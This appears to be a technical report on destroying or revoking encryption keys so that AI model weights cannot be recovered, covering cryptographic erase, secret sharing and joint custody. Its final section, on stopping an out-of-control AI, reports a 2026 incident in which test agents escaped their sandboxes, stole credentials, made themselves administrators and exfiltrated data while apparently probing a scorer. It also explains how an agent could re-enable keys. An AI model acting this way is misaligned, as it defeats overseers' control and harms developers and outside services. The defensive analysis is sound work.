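A waiting period gives the company time to catch an unwanted deletion. An intruder with administrator rights might order the deletion of every root key to cause damage or demand a ransom. If the security team checks its keys once a week and the intruder gives the order at a random time, a 7-day wait would always include a check, but a 24-hour wait would include one only about 14% of the time.

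AWS customers can discover the problem sooner by setting an alarm that goes off when anyone tries to use a key that is pending deletion. But the alarm will not go off for an archived checkpoint that nobody opens. If the company reads a backup once a year, it will probably not do so during AWS's 30-day wait, or even during Google's longest wait of 120 days.

Google recommends disabling a key and watching for errors before scheduling its destruction. If a process that might need the key runs every three months, the key should stay disabled until that process has run successfully without it. A key can stay disabled indefinitely, so a company could leave it disabled for a full year to cover an annual backup test.

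The waiting period also helps anyone who wants the model back. An employee who disagreed with the decision, an intruder or an AI agent with overly broad permissions could cancel the deletion and make the key usable again. A longer wait gives the company more time to discover a malicious deletion, but it also gives someone who opposes a legitimate deletion more time to get the permissions needed to cancel it.

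Splitting the permissions between two people reduces this risk. Google lets organisations require that a key be disabled before anyone can schedule its destruction. They can then let one person disable and enable keys and a second person destroy and restore them. A restored key comes back disabled, so neither person alone could make it usable again. This works only if nobody else, such as a general administrator, can grant themselves both permissions.

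The company should also check that the deletion happened. AWS records one log entry when someone schedules a deletion and another when it deletes the key. If the second entry is missing after the deadline, someone may have cancelled the deletion.

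## When does destroying the key make the weights unrecoverable?

Destroying the root key makes the weights unrecoverable only if no other key can open a surviving encrypted copy and no unencrypted copy survives. A company can encrypt the weights well enough that nobody can realistically break the encryption, but finding every copy of the keys and the weights is much harder.

### NIST's conditions for cryptographic erase

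NIST published the final version of Chandramouli and Hibbard's guidelines on 26 September 2025, replacing a 2014 edition. Chandramouli and Hibbard now refer readers to other standards for most ways of erasing data, but still give their own advice on cryptographic erase. That advice matters most in the cloud, where customers have no access to the physical disks. BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, says cryptographic erase is the only viable method for virtual storage.

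The guidelines cover five conditions. The table applies BitRaser's summary of them to the example deployment.

| Condition | What it requires | In the example deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the encryption | Algorithms with a security strength of at least 128 bits | Met if every key in the chain is a 256-bit AES key |
| Encryption of all the data | No sensitive data on the storage device in plain form, since that needs another method of erasure | Met for object storage if the company encrypted the files before uploading them, but the root key does not cover the local drives |
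| Destruction of the keys | Destruction of all related keys, including those that wrap other keys or generate them | Uncertain, because a server or a person may have kept data keys |
| Quality of the implementation | Sound methods of generating, wrapping and deriving keys | Depends on the company's own software as well as the provider's HSMs |
| Records | Details of the device, the encryption settings, the handling of keys and any errors | The company has to assemble these from its own logs and the provider's |

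The company has to destroy every unencrypted copy of a data key, but it can leave the wrapped copies, because those are useless once the root key is gone.

Chandramouli and Hibbard also address keys managed outside the storage device. According to NIST's announcement, the final text clarifies when such keys are "potentially acceptable", so the guidelines neither forbid them nor approve them in general. BitRaser's summary cautions that cryptographic erase may be unsuitable if anyone has backed up the keys, deposited them with a third party or stored them externally, because someone could use those copies to recover the data.

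The simplest case is a drive that encrypts its own contents and never releases the key. A cloud root key is kept outside the drives by design, whether in AWS's HSMs or on the company's premises, so the company needs to know everywhere the key has been before it can rely on destroying it.

The guidelines also recommend destroying a key by zeroization, which means overwriting the memory that holds it. Moving a key file to a laptop's recycle bin does not zeroize the key, because nothing is overwritten. Connolly writes in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2* that the guidelines also recommend moving to FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for encryption hardware and software.

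### Why guessing the key fails

Ordinary computers cannot feasibly search the 2^256 possible values of a 256-bit key. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would need roughly the square root of that number of steps, which is 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion steps a second, far more than any existing quantum computer could manage, the search would take about 10^22 years.

Adding machines speeds up Grover's algorithm less than it speeds up an ordinary search. The algorithm's steps must run one after another, so a million quantum computers that divided the keys among them would finish only 1,000 times sooner than one, after about 10^19 years.

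Keys at the 128-bit minimum have a much smaller safety margin. Grover's algorithm would need about 2^64 steps, which would take the same imaginary machine 585 years, or a million such machines about seven months. Connolly reports that the guidelines warn that quantum computing or other advances could make cryptographic erase insufficient for data that stays sensitive for a long time. A developer that wants its weights to stay unreadable for decades should therefore use 256-bit keys throughout.

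Imported keys and keys released to attested software usually travel under public-key encryption, and a large quantum computer could break the most common forms of it. An eavesdropper could record an encrypted data key today, keep a stolen copy of the checkpoint, and decrypt both years after the company has destroyed the root key. Suhler (2024), in *Storage Sanitization*, notes that NIST has standardised algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, and that devices sold to the US government will have to support them. The company would need to adopt such algorithms before it sends the keys, because a later upgrade cannot protect keys already recorded.

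Poorly generated keys are a more immediate danger. A key may be 256 bits long but come from a faulty program that can produce only 2^40 different keys, about a trillion. A machine that tried a billion a second would test them all in 18 minutes. Destroying the root key would not help, because the attacker would guess the data key directly.

Most self-encrypting drives use XTS-AES encryption, and a 2025 revision of its standard limits how much data one key may encrypt. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026) gives the recommended limit as 1 tebibyte (about 1.1 TB) and the absolute limit as 256 tebibytes. A disk that held the whole 2 TB checkpoint under one such key would exceed the recommended limit.

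Their slides attribute the limit to the risk of someone finding the key by brute force, but the figures above make that implausible for a 256-bit key. A better-established concern is that coincidences between encrypted blocks can reveal a little about their contents. At 256 tebibytes, the chance of one is roughly one in a trillion, so a 2 TB disk would not expose the weights. If the company encrypts 1,000 files with separate keys, each key covers only 2 gigabytes.

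### Data keys in memory and logs

Data keys are more likely to survive than root keys because a server receives them each time it loads the model. A data key written as text fits on one line of a log. If an engineer set a program to record every reply from the key service, perhaps to investigate a fault, the program would write all 1,000 data keys to its log. The company's logging system might then copy that log to several places and keep it for years.

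Crash reports can contain keys too, because some include everything that was in the program's memory. So can a snapshot of a running virtual machine if it includes the memory. An attacker who found such a file would not need to know where the key was in it. A key could start at any of about a trillion positions in a 1 TB file, but a program that tested a billion positions a second against the encrypted checkpoint would finish in about 17 minutes.

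The company can run a similar search on its own logs and crash reports, but it should do so before destroying the root key, because afterwards it would no longer have the data keys to compare with what it finds. The search exposes the data keys again, so the company should run it on an isolated machine and erase that machine's memory when the search is done.

A small risk on each server adds up across many servers. If each of the 100 servers independently had a 1% chance of having saved the full set of data keys, the chance that at least one had done so would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A thief with only 990 of the 1,000 data keys could still read about 99% of the weights and might be able to repair the model with further training.

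The company's software is also harder to check than an HSM. In a July 2025 draft that NIST has since withdrawn, Chandramouli and Hibbard warned that encryption software typically stores keys in the file system or another place that other programs can reach. They advised combining cryptographic erase with another method unless the organisation was confident it had protected the keys and destroyed every copy.

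### Backups of the root key

A backup of the root key can completely reverse its destruction if some system can still use the backup to unwrap the data keys. This is less of a risk for a root key that AWS generated inside its own HSMs. A company that imports its key or runs its own HSMs has to account for the original, any HSM backups and any copy it gave to another organisation for safekeeping. A year-old backup tape may contain the key even if the company has removed it from every working machine.

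Providers also keep backups. Google commits to purging destroyed key material from its systems within 45 days. If those 45 days start when the waiting period ends, the key material could remain for up to 75 days after the deletion order with Google's default 30-day wait, or 165 days with the longest wait of 120 days.

During those 45 days, neither the company's employees nor an intruder in its account can restore the key through Google's service, but remnants of the key may still exist on Google's machines. A company that worries about Google itself, or about a government with power over Google, should not count the key as gone until the 45 days are over.

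### Why changing the root key does not replace the data keys

Companies often change their root keys on a schedule, a practice called rotation. Anything stolen before a rotation is usually still usable afterward, because rotation doesn't change the data keys.

The company encrypts the weights with a data key, encrypts ("wraps") that data key with a root key, and stores both results. When it introduces a new root key, the key service uses it to wrap new data keys but leaves the encrypted weights and the old wrapped data key unchanged. The company can also ask the service to unwrap the old data key and wrap it again with the new root key, but this changes neither the data key itself nor the encrypted weights. Someone who saved the data key before the rotation and has the encrypted weights can therefore still decrypt them without either root key.

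The providers work this way because rewrapping is quick, whereas replacing the data keys would mean decrypting and re-encrypting all 2 TB.

If the company suspects that someone has kept D, it has to do that larger job:

1. It generates a new data key, D2, for each file.
2. It decrypts the file with D and encrypts it again with D2.
3. It deletes the old encrypted file, including earlier versions and backups.
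4. It destroys its own copies of D, or the root keys that wrap them.

Destroying the key protects the weights only if no one else has already copied both the key and the encrypted weights. Someone with both can decrypt the weights, and nothing the company does to its own files or keys can prevent that.

Rewrapping can also undermine a planned destruction. If a backup program has rewrapped D under R2, destroying R1 makes K1 useless but leaves K2 usable. The company should therefore check the key service's logs for rewrapping under another key before it destroys a root key. But if a program unwrapped D and then rewrapped it with its own software, those logs would show only an ordinary request to load the model.

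### Copies that the key never protected

Many copies of the weights may never have been encrypted under the root key. An engineer may have exported the model to a workstation to test it, or a partner company may have received a copy and encrypted it under its own key. A training program may have saved unencrypted checkpoints to a temporary disk. Encrypting the checkpoints later does not necessarily overwrite the disk blocks that held the originals, which is one reason NIST's conditions cover all the data on a device.

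Some copies differ from the original. Engineers often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the company's model would take up 500 gigabytes instead of 2 TB. A search for files identical to the checkpoint would miss the quantised copy, which might perform almost as well. A checkpoint saved shortly before the end of training could also be nearly as capable as the finished model.

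Models fine-tuned from the original raise the same problem, because they are often complete new checkpoints with their own data keys, perhaps in another team's cloud account. If fine-tuning changes the original weights W by Δ, the new weights are W' = W + Δ. Someone with W' has a model that can probably do most of what the original could. If they also have Δ, they can subtract it to recover W, apart from small rounding errors.

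Some fine-tuning methods save only Δ, in a small file called an adapter. An adapter cannot run without the original weights W, so making W unrecoverable disables the adapter too, unless someone has already merged the two into a complete model.

The company could protect a model and all its descendants with one root key, so that deleting the key would lock them all. But then it could not destroy a dangerous version without also losing the safe ones. With a separate root key for each version, it could destroy them selectively, but it would have to keep an accurate list of which models came from which. It would need to have that list before an emergency, because the files may not record where they came from.

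### The Codefinger attacks of January 2025

Criminals have already locked cloud customers out of their own data by withholding encryption keys. *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025), by the security company Halcyon, describes attacks in which a group known as Codefinger encrypted customers' files in Amazon's S3 storage and demanded payment for the keys. Halcyon knew of no way to recover the data without paying.

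ITPro reported that Halcyon had identified two victims, and that the attacks appeared to be the first in which ransomware operators had used this feature of Amazon's storage. The attackers also marked the files for deletion within seven days to pressure the victims. Until then, the files were still in storage, but their owners couldn't read them.

Victims of such attacks could restore their data if they had turned on versioning, a setting that keeps earlier versions of each file, according to CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025). The Singapore government issued this alert ten days after Halcyon's report, and it appears to describe the same campaign.

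Two known victims are enough to show that the method works on real cloud storage, but not how often victims have usable backups. Backups saved some of the ransomware victims, but a company that wants to destroy its own weights would have to deliberately delete any backups that would allow recovery. Suppose it first uploaded a checkpoint without encrypting it, then replaced it with a version encrypted under its own key. If versioning was on, the storage service could still have the first upload, which would remain readable after the company destroyed the key.

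### What the company can prove to an outsider

Suppose the company says it has destroyed the root key of a dangerous model, and a regulator wants proof. If the regulator can send an inspector beforehand, the inspector could establish quite a lot:

1. The inspector records a fingerprint of each encrypted file, so that the company cannot swap the files later.
2. The company loads the model from those files while the inspector watches. This shows that the files contain the model and that the root key opens them.
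3. The HSM, if it supports this, signs a statement that it generated the root key internally and does not allow anyone to export it.
4. The company erases the demonstration server and orders the deletion of the key.
5. After the waiting period, the inspector checks the provider's log for the entry that records the deletion.

Without step 2, the company could destroy an unrelated key and present a genuine log entry for it. The log matters in step 5 because a failed attempt to load the model could also mean that the key was only disabled.

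The inspector also has to trust the HSM's manufacturer and, for a cloud key, the provider that runs the machines and writes the log. The inspector cannot confirm that the key was destroyed by examining the encrypted files, because destroying the key does not change them.

Reading a physical drive also can't confirm that its key is gone. Suhler explains that erasing a drive's key can invalidate its error-correcting codes, which makes attempts to read the drive fail. A recent addition to the standard for solid-state drives lets an inspector read the drive anyway. This could reveal unencrypted data left on it, but well-encrypted data looks random whether or not anyone still has the key.

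As Connolly explains, NIST's guidelines distinguish between verification, which confirms that an erasure operation finished successfully, and validation, which confirms that it effectively erased the data. A log entry can verify that the provider deleted a root key. To validate that the weights are gone, the company would need a complete inventory of every copy and every key that could decrypt one.

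A standard certificate of sanitisation would not contain that inventory. BitRaser's list of what belongs on one includes the device's manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool, and the people who checked the result. A cloud customer usually doesn't know which disks hold its files. For model weights, a more useful certificate would list the checkpoint and its descendants, the root key and its versions, every system that ever received a data key, and the log entries for each deletion.

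Even that certificate could not prove that no copy of the weights exists, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The inspector would see the same files, HSM statement and deletion log whether or not an employee had copied the decrypted weights to a private drive a year earlier.

Attestation could narrow this gap if the company had used it from the start. The inspector could rule out many ways of making a copy if records showed that the key service had released the data keys only to approved programs, and that those programs could not export weights. But the weights were unencrypted during training, before the company encrypted the first checkpoint, so the inspector would need similar evidence about the training servers and about every approved program used since then.

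Specialists in data erasure have not agreed on what would count as proof of erasure. In 2024, Suhler described a scheme in which a storage device encrypts each person's files with a separate key, and asked how to prove that "all copies of that key have been purged". In January 2026, Chandramouli and colleagues still listed proof of sanitisation as an open question for standards.

Researchers have made more progress on defining what destroying a key should achieve. *SoK* (Aikebaier, 2026), a preprint, examines how to erase personal data from public ledgers such as Bitcoin's, where anyone can keep the encrypted records forever. A thief can likewise keep a stolen encrypted checkpoint.

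Aikebaier's definition builds on a standard test in cryptography. An attacker chooses two messages and receives an encrypted version of one of them. In this variant, the attacker can also take over some of the people or machines that hold the key and gather information that leaks each time the key changes. After the key is destroyed, the attacker must guess which message was encrypted. The erasure is secure if the guess is right hardly more than half the time.

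The preprint proves such results for several arrangements of keys, and shows that designs that rely only on a time delay cannot meet the definition. But these proofs concern what someone can learn from encrypted data, so they can't cover a decrypted copy made before the key was destroyed. Aikebaier also lists as unsolved two problems that matter to AI developers: keeping destruction secure against quantum computers, and auditing a key over its whole life without having to trust any single party.

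## Can several parties share control of the key?

The company in the example can divide its root key among five holders so that any three can use it together, but any two who combine their shares learn nothing about it. Three holders can also lock the weights by refusing to take part, because the remaining two cannot use the key. A single administrator can re-enable an ordinary cloud key but could not override the three holders' refusal. However, schemes that make locking easier also make it more likely that a mistake will permanently destroy the key.

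### Splitting a key with a polynomial

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution gives each person one number instead. If three people are required, for example, the secret can be the starting height of a parabola, because three points determine the parabola, while two fit any starting height.

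In a small example, the secret key D is 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 13, so 18 counts as 5.

1. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks two random numbers, say 4 and 2, and forms q(x) = 5 + 4x + 2x². The secret is q(0).
2. The dealer gives holder 1 the value q(1), holder 2 the value q(2), and so on. The five shares are 11, 8, 9, 1 and 10.
3. The dealer erases the polynomial and the key.
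4. Later, holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the key as D = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3) = 33 − 24 + 9 = 18, which counts as 5.

Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. Holders 1 and 2 alone know only that D = 9 + q(3). q(3) is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 12, so D is too, and no amount of computing power could narrow it down. For a 256-bit key, the dealer would use a prime larger than 2^256 instead of 13, and each share would be about 32 bytes long.

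### How many holders it takes to lock the weights

Suppose there are n holders and any t of them can use the key. If b holders refuse, the remaining n − b cannot use the key when n − b is smaller than t, so the smallest number that can block use is n − t + 1. These n − t + 1 holders can change their minds later if they only refuse, but if they destroy every copy of their shares, the key is gone, because the t − 1 remaining shares reveal nothing about the key.

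The table assumes that each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share by accident over the life of the scheme and an 80% chance of being reachable and willing to lock within an hour of an alarm. It treats the holders as independent.

| Scheme | Holders needed to unlock | Holders who can lock or destroy | Chance of locking within an hour | Chance of losing the key by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
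| One holder | 1 | 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 94% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 99.97% | 23% |

When five parties hold shares of the key, requiring all five shares to use it, instead of any three, makes a failed lock almost impossible but makes accidental loss about 200 times as likely. The key is then more than four times as likely to be lost as one held by a single party. Backing up the shares would reduce that risk but make it harder to destroy the key deliberately.

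The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members invent such schemes, lost a key this way in 2025. Schneier reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that three trustees each held part of the key to the association's online election, and all three parts were needed to count the votes. One trustee irretrievably lost his part, so the association had to annul the election. heise online's *WTF* remarked that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. According to Graham Turner of the news site Digit, the association is now adopting a scheme that needs only two of the three parts. If each trustee has a 5% risk of losing their part, this change reduces the chance of losing the key from 14% to 0.7%. The association could hold another vote, but a company that lost its only checkpoint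 would have to train the model again.

A lost share can go unnoticed for years if nobody uses the key. *How to Back Up High-Value Secret Keys* (Garg, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for keys that people need perhaps once a year, which continually checks that custodians still have their shares. When recovery required 67 of 100 custodians, creating a backup took 10 seconds and recovery took less than 2 milliseconds. Accidental loss would be extremely unlikely, but 34 custodians would have to refuse before the key was locked. The system protects signing keys, so a company would have to adapt it for decryption.

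### Rebuilding the key, or decrypting without it

Shamir imagined executives who sign company cheques by inserting cards into a device. The device assembles the signing key from three shares, uses it and destroys it, so the whole key is briefly in one place. Anyone who had altered the device to save a copy could use the key alone from then on, and the other holders could not stop them by refusing to use their shares.

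Threshold decryption avoids that moment. *Thetacrypt* (2025), which presents a service for running such schemes, describes it as public-key encryption that only a sufficiently large group can reverse. Each holder computes a partial answer from their own share, and someone combines the answers. In one common type, the wrapped data key comes with a number c, and unwrapping it requires c raised to the power D. Holders 1, 2 and 3 from the example would send back c^11, c^8 and c^9. The same multipliers as before then give:

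(c^11)^3 × (c^8)^−3 × c^9 = c^18 = c^5

The last step works because the scheme uses numbers for which c^13 = 1. The holders have applied the key without anyone assembling it. With numbers as large as those used in practice, nobody could work out a share from a partial answer.

The setup can still leak the key if a dealer creates it and keeps a copy. *Thetacrypt* describes an alternative, distributed key generation, in which the holders create their shares together and the whole key never exists anywhere. NIST is standardising threshold methods, and a related method, splitting signing keys, is already widely used for money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes it as the most widely deployed blockchain use of multi-party computation, a family of methods that let parties calculate something together without revealing their own data.

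Threshold decryption protects only the root key, so the company would still need attestation to protect the unwrapped data keys, and it would need leases to stop a running model. If each lease renewal required partial answers from t of the n holders, any n − t + 1 holders could stop the model by withholding theirs.

The holders' equipment would then have to be very reliable. If each of five holders' systems worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, renewals would be impossible for about 44 hours a year if all five holders were needed, 5 minutes if any four were enough, and less than a second if any three were enough. The holders would also need programs that answered renewal requests automatically, so they would have to switch those programs off to lock the model.

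### Approval rules in AWS and Azure

An HSM can also store the whole key and block its use until enough people approve. To the people involved, this looks the same as splitting the key, but the protection depends on the HSM's software and on who can change the approval rule.

AWS's *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI* describes how a customer using its dedicated HSMs can require several users to approve the use of a particular key to wrap or unwrap other keys. The customer sets the number of approvals required when generating, importing or unwrapping that key, and it can't exceed the number of users who share the key.

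AWS does not list key deletion among the operations that can require quorum approval. AWS's *deleteKey*, which documents an older tool, specifies that only a key's owner can delete it. Together these suggest that one person may be able to destroy a key even if using it requires three people's approval. That would be convenient in an emergency, but it would also let one disgruntled employee destroy the weights. The company should test this before relying on quorum approval.

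Administrators can also change their own approval rules, but AWS requires each change to have at least as many approvals as the current rule specifies. In AWS's example, changing these rules initially requires only one approval, and an administrator raises that number alone. A company that wants protection from its own administrators has to raise that number first.

AWS also recommends having at least two more administrators than the rule requires, so that the customer isn't locked out. An action would then be blocked only if at least three administrators refused to approve it.

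Azure's Managed HSM uses real secret sharing, but for disaster recovery. According to Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview*, the customer must download a file called the security domain, which contains what is needed to rebuild the HSM. The customer supplies three to ten key pairs and chooses how many are needed to open the file. In Microsoft's example, four employees each hold a key and any two can open the file, although the same page recommends a quorum of at least three. Microsoft tells customers to keep the keys offline, on separate devices in separate places.

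This quorum controls only recovery. If all four employees refused to cooperate, the HSM would keep unwrapping data keys as usual. If they destroyed their keys, the company could no longer recover from a disaster, but the weights would stay readable as long as the HSM worked. To lock the weights, someone still has to disable the root key.

A single administrator may also be able to get around the quorum. When Microsoft announced external keys, it said that recovery requires the customer's quorum, so no one person can act alone. But according to Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China, one user with the Managed HSM Administrator role can download the security domain again under a new set of keys. An administrator who generated all of those keys could meet the quorum alone and, with a backup of the HSM's keys, could try to rebuild the HSM elsewhere. Microsoft recommends setting alerts for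 these downloads and controlling the role more tightly.

### Proposals for joint custody of frontier weights

No government or AI developer appears to have published a detailed design for joint custody of the key to a frontier model. Researchers have proposed ways to share control of a model, and at least one policy proposal includes splitting the weights between countries.

*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) suggested dividing the weights themselves. One party could hold a network's first layer and another the rest, so both would have to consent every time the model ran. Either party could therefore stop a running model by refusing, whereas withholding a root key only stops a model from being loaded again. But the parties would have to exchange data for every word. If a round trip between them took 50 milliseconds, the model could produce at most 20 words a second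 in any one reply.

The split is also much weaker than Shamir's, because a party might recreate the missing weights by further training. The paper found this easier for residual networks, in which data can bypass some layers. Current language models generally use that design.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed other ways to share control, including multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption, and cited slowdowns of about 100 times for models that work on encrypted data. It also described a hypothetical approach in which the model runs in protected hardware under rules that all parties could check. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* puts the overhead of running models with confidential computing below 7%, so speed is no longer the main obstacle to the hardware approach, but the parties would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

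*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, contains the clearest proposal for sharing control among states. It describes a joint project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work, with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to each founding member, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

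Splitting the key is meant to stop the United States, which would have 52% of the votes and half of the data centres, from taking over the project once it succeeded. A treaty could forbid a takeover, but a split key would also make the stored weights unreadable without the other countries' help.

A two-thirds threshold would require six of the nine countries, so any four could block decryption. If each country had one share, the United States could neither unlock the weights nor keep them locked by itself, which might make the plan hard to accept in Washington. Shamir's scheme allows countries to hold different numbers of shares. Suppose the United States had four shares, the other eight countries had one each, and decryption required nine. The United States would need five partners to decrypt the weights, and the other eight could not decrypt them without it.

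Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. It describes the key split in only a few lines. Designers would also have to decide who generates the key, whether six governments must approve every server restart, and how a country replaces a lost share.

The split would not stop copies already running in American data centres. Forethought therefore also proposes kill switches that the leaders of all founding members could use. It is doubtful whether these would still work after the host country had seized the data centres.

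### Deadlock, coercion and earlier copies

Shamir warned that giving every member of a group a veto can paralyse it. Under Forethought's plan, four countries in a trade dispute with the others could refuse to let the model restart after a security update, even if they had no objection to the model itself. Lowering the threshold would reduce this risk, but more countries would then have to agree to lock a dangerous model.

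Someone who wants the weights destroyed has to coerce or hack only the blocking group, which is two holders in a 4-of-5 scheme. Counting holders can also be misleading, because five companies in one country may all have to obey the same court, and five HSMs of the same model may all have the same flaw.

The attacker in Aikebaier's analysis can coerce custodians and choose new targets during the attack. For keys split by Shamir's method, the proven limit on the attacker's success grows with the number of times the key changes. Shamir recommended replacing the shares often, because an attacker can't combine stolen shares from different sets. The two are compatible, since replacement makes old stolen shares less useful but each change is another chance for information to leak. Aikebaier describes how much leakage such a scheme can tolerate as an open problem. For joint custody of weights, every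 holder would also have to destroy their old shares, because any three old shares from a 3-of-5 scheme would still reveal the key if it hadn't changed.

Splitting the key does not affect copies of the weights that the developer made beforehand. The holders could instead generate the key together before training and accept only attested training servers, so that every checkpoint was under joint control from the start. They would still have to make sure that no insider had copied the weights during training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the similar problem of keeping a model's weights at a few known sites under security that another country can verify. It warns that security strong enough to resist the most capable states could take many years to build.

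## Would revoking keys stop an AI system that is out of control?

If an AI system were out of control, acting in ways its developer did not authorise and could not readily stop, revoking the root key would prevent anyone from starting the model again from its encrypted files. Revocation would not stop copies that are already running or lock readable copies elsewhere. How much it helps depends on where the weights are at the time and what the system has permission to do.

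| Situation | What revocation achieves | What it leaves untouched | What must accompany it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is stored but not running | Nobody can load it from files encrypted under the key | Saved data keys, readable copies and other models | Blocking access to the files and searching for other copies |
| The model is running in its developer's account | Replacement servers cannot load it | Running copies, and anything the model has already set up | Stopping the servers and cleaning up |
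| The model holds permissions over keys or storage | Little, until it loses those permissions | Its ability to re-enable the key or copy the files | Orders from an account it cannot reach |
| Someone has copied or published the weights | Locks copies still encrypted under the key | Every readable copy | Takedown requests and defences against misuse |

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

An incident at OpenAI shows how an AI system can get out of control. It began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can break into software. The models worked as agents, meaning a program carried out the commands they wrote. Each agent had a sandbox, an isolated computer with no direct internet access. Agents got out through Artifactory, the internal service that supplied their software packages. By 13 July they had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models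 and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation, done for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

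The incident is useful evidence about response times and stolen credentials. It is much weaker evidence about weights, because OpenAI does not state in its technical report of 26 August whether the agents reached any, and the METR team's remit did not include the extent of the security breach.

The alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came on Sunday 19 July at 12:03 UTC, or 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. By then, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The intervals below come from the timestamps in OpenAI's report.

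| Time after the alert | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 hours 40 minutes | Agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, from a cloud service that stores them |
| 3 hours 56 minutes | Agents gained full control of an underlying server |
| 4 hours 45 minutes | An agent created an administrator account |
| 5 hours 34 minutes | Staff began to stop the test runs |
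| 12 hours 52 minutes | Staff deleted that administrator account |
| About 4 days | OpenAI had locked down the weights of the model family mainly responsible |
| About 10 days | OpenAI shut down one more checkpoint from that family |

A faster key service would have made almost no difference, because a key service usually starts refusing requests within about a minute, and staff took 334 minutes to begin stopping the test. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had already traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

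OpenAI has since set tighter time limits for alerts from the system that monitors its models' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

### A stored model

A model that is not running cannot act, but an engineer, a scheduled job, a thief or another AI system could start it. Revocation works best in this case, because one order locks every checkpoint under the root key, including any that the staff have forgotten.

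Developers sometimes overlook checkpoints. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down everything that used the model family, but it then found a low-traffic checkpoint still running and shut it down on 29 July. If the whole family had shared a root key, revoking that key on 19 July would not have stopped the running copy, but would have prevented it from reloading.

Locking one model has no effect on the others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Revoking that model's key might eventually have taken a commercial product offline. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to make themselves administrators. A company that locks only the model it first suspects could therefore leave other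 models free to continue the same activity.

### A model running in its developer's account

Revoking the key does not affect weights already in GPU memory, so the company also has to stop the servers. If the system is an agent, it may be quicker to disconnect the machines that run its commands, which are usually separate from those running the model. The model can still write commands, but they have no effect on the outside world. On 20 July, OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing network access from its research sandboxes.

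Stopping a model does not remove what it has already set up. At Hugging Face, agents installed a script that fetched new instructions from a public dataset every five seconds. A script like that could keep running after the model had stopped, and anyone able to write to the dataset could control it. Revoking a root key also would not have done the cleanup on OpenAI's own systems, where staff had to shut down six groups of programs that the models had created, delete 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

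### A model with permissions over keys or storage

An agent with administrator rights could re-enable the root key as soon as someone disabled it. It could also rewrap the data keys under its own key, or sabotage the company by scheduling the root key for deletion. If it controlled a server that was allowed to load the model, it would not need administrator rights, because it could request the data keys as that server.

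The agents at OpenAI came fairly close to this position. The 956 secrets included Artifactory's master keys and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents also obtained tokens for the service that manages cloud identities and permissions. OpenAI does not say whether any of these could have unwrapped an encrypted checkpoint. But an alarm that goes off when someone re-enables a key is of little use if the agent can interfere with it, so the company should run the alarm from a separate account.

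Deleting an intruder's accounts may not be enough to keep it out. Agents had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens, so they could issue themselves a new token whenever they lost one. A company in that position has to replace the signing key before it can trust any change to permissions.

One agent cloned a server's disk in OpenAI's cloud account and tried to attach the clone to a program it controlled. The first attempt failed, but a second succeeded shortly afterwards. Disabling a root key might have helped here, because an encrypted disk can't be attached while its root key is disabled.

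The company should therefore revoke the key using an account that no AI system can access. If it suspects that an agent has reached even that account, it should switch off the proxy for an external key or use the controls on its own hardware security module (HSM).

### Weights that have left the developer's control

Revocation works on stolen encrypted files wherever they are, as it did for Perlman's captured spy ship, but it achieves nothing if the thief also has the data keys or a readable copy of the weights.

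An agent could also re-encrypt the weights with its own key. At Hugging Face, an agent downloaded a private 16 MB archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Revoking the company's root key would not lock a checkpoint copied out this way.

The 2 TB checkpoint in the example is 125,000 times as large as that archive, which gives the company a chance to slow the copying. At the full speed of a 100-gigabit connection, a server could have sent 125 copies in the 334 minutes between OpenAI's alert and its first order to stop. If the company limited each server's outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, one copy would take 44 hours. In 334 minutes, a server could send an eighth of the checkpoint, or half of a version compressed to 500 gigabytes. The limit would have to cover all the servers together, because 100 servers each sending a different part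 at that rate could finish in 27 minutes.

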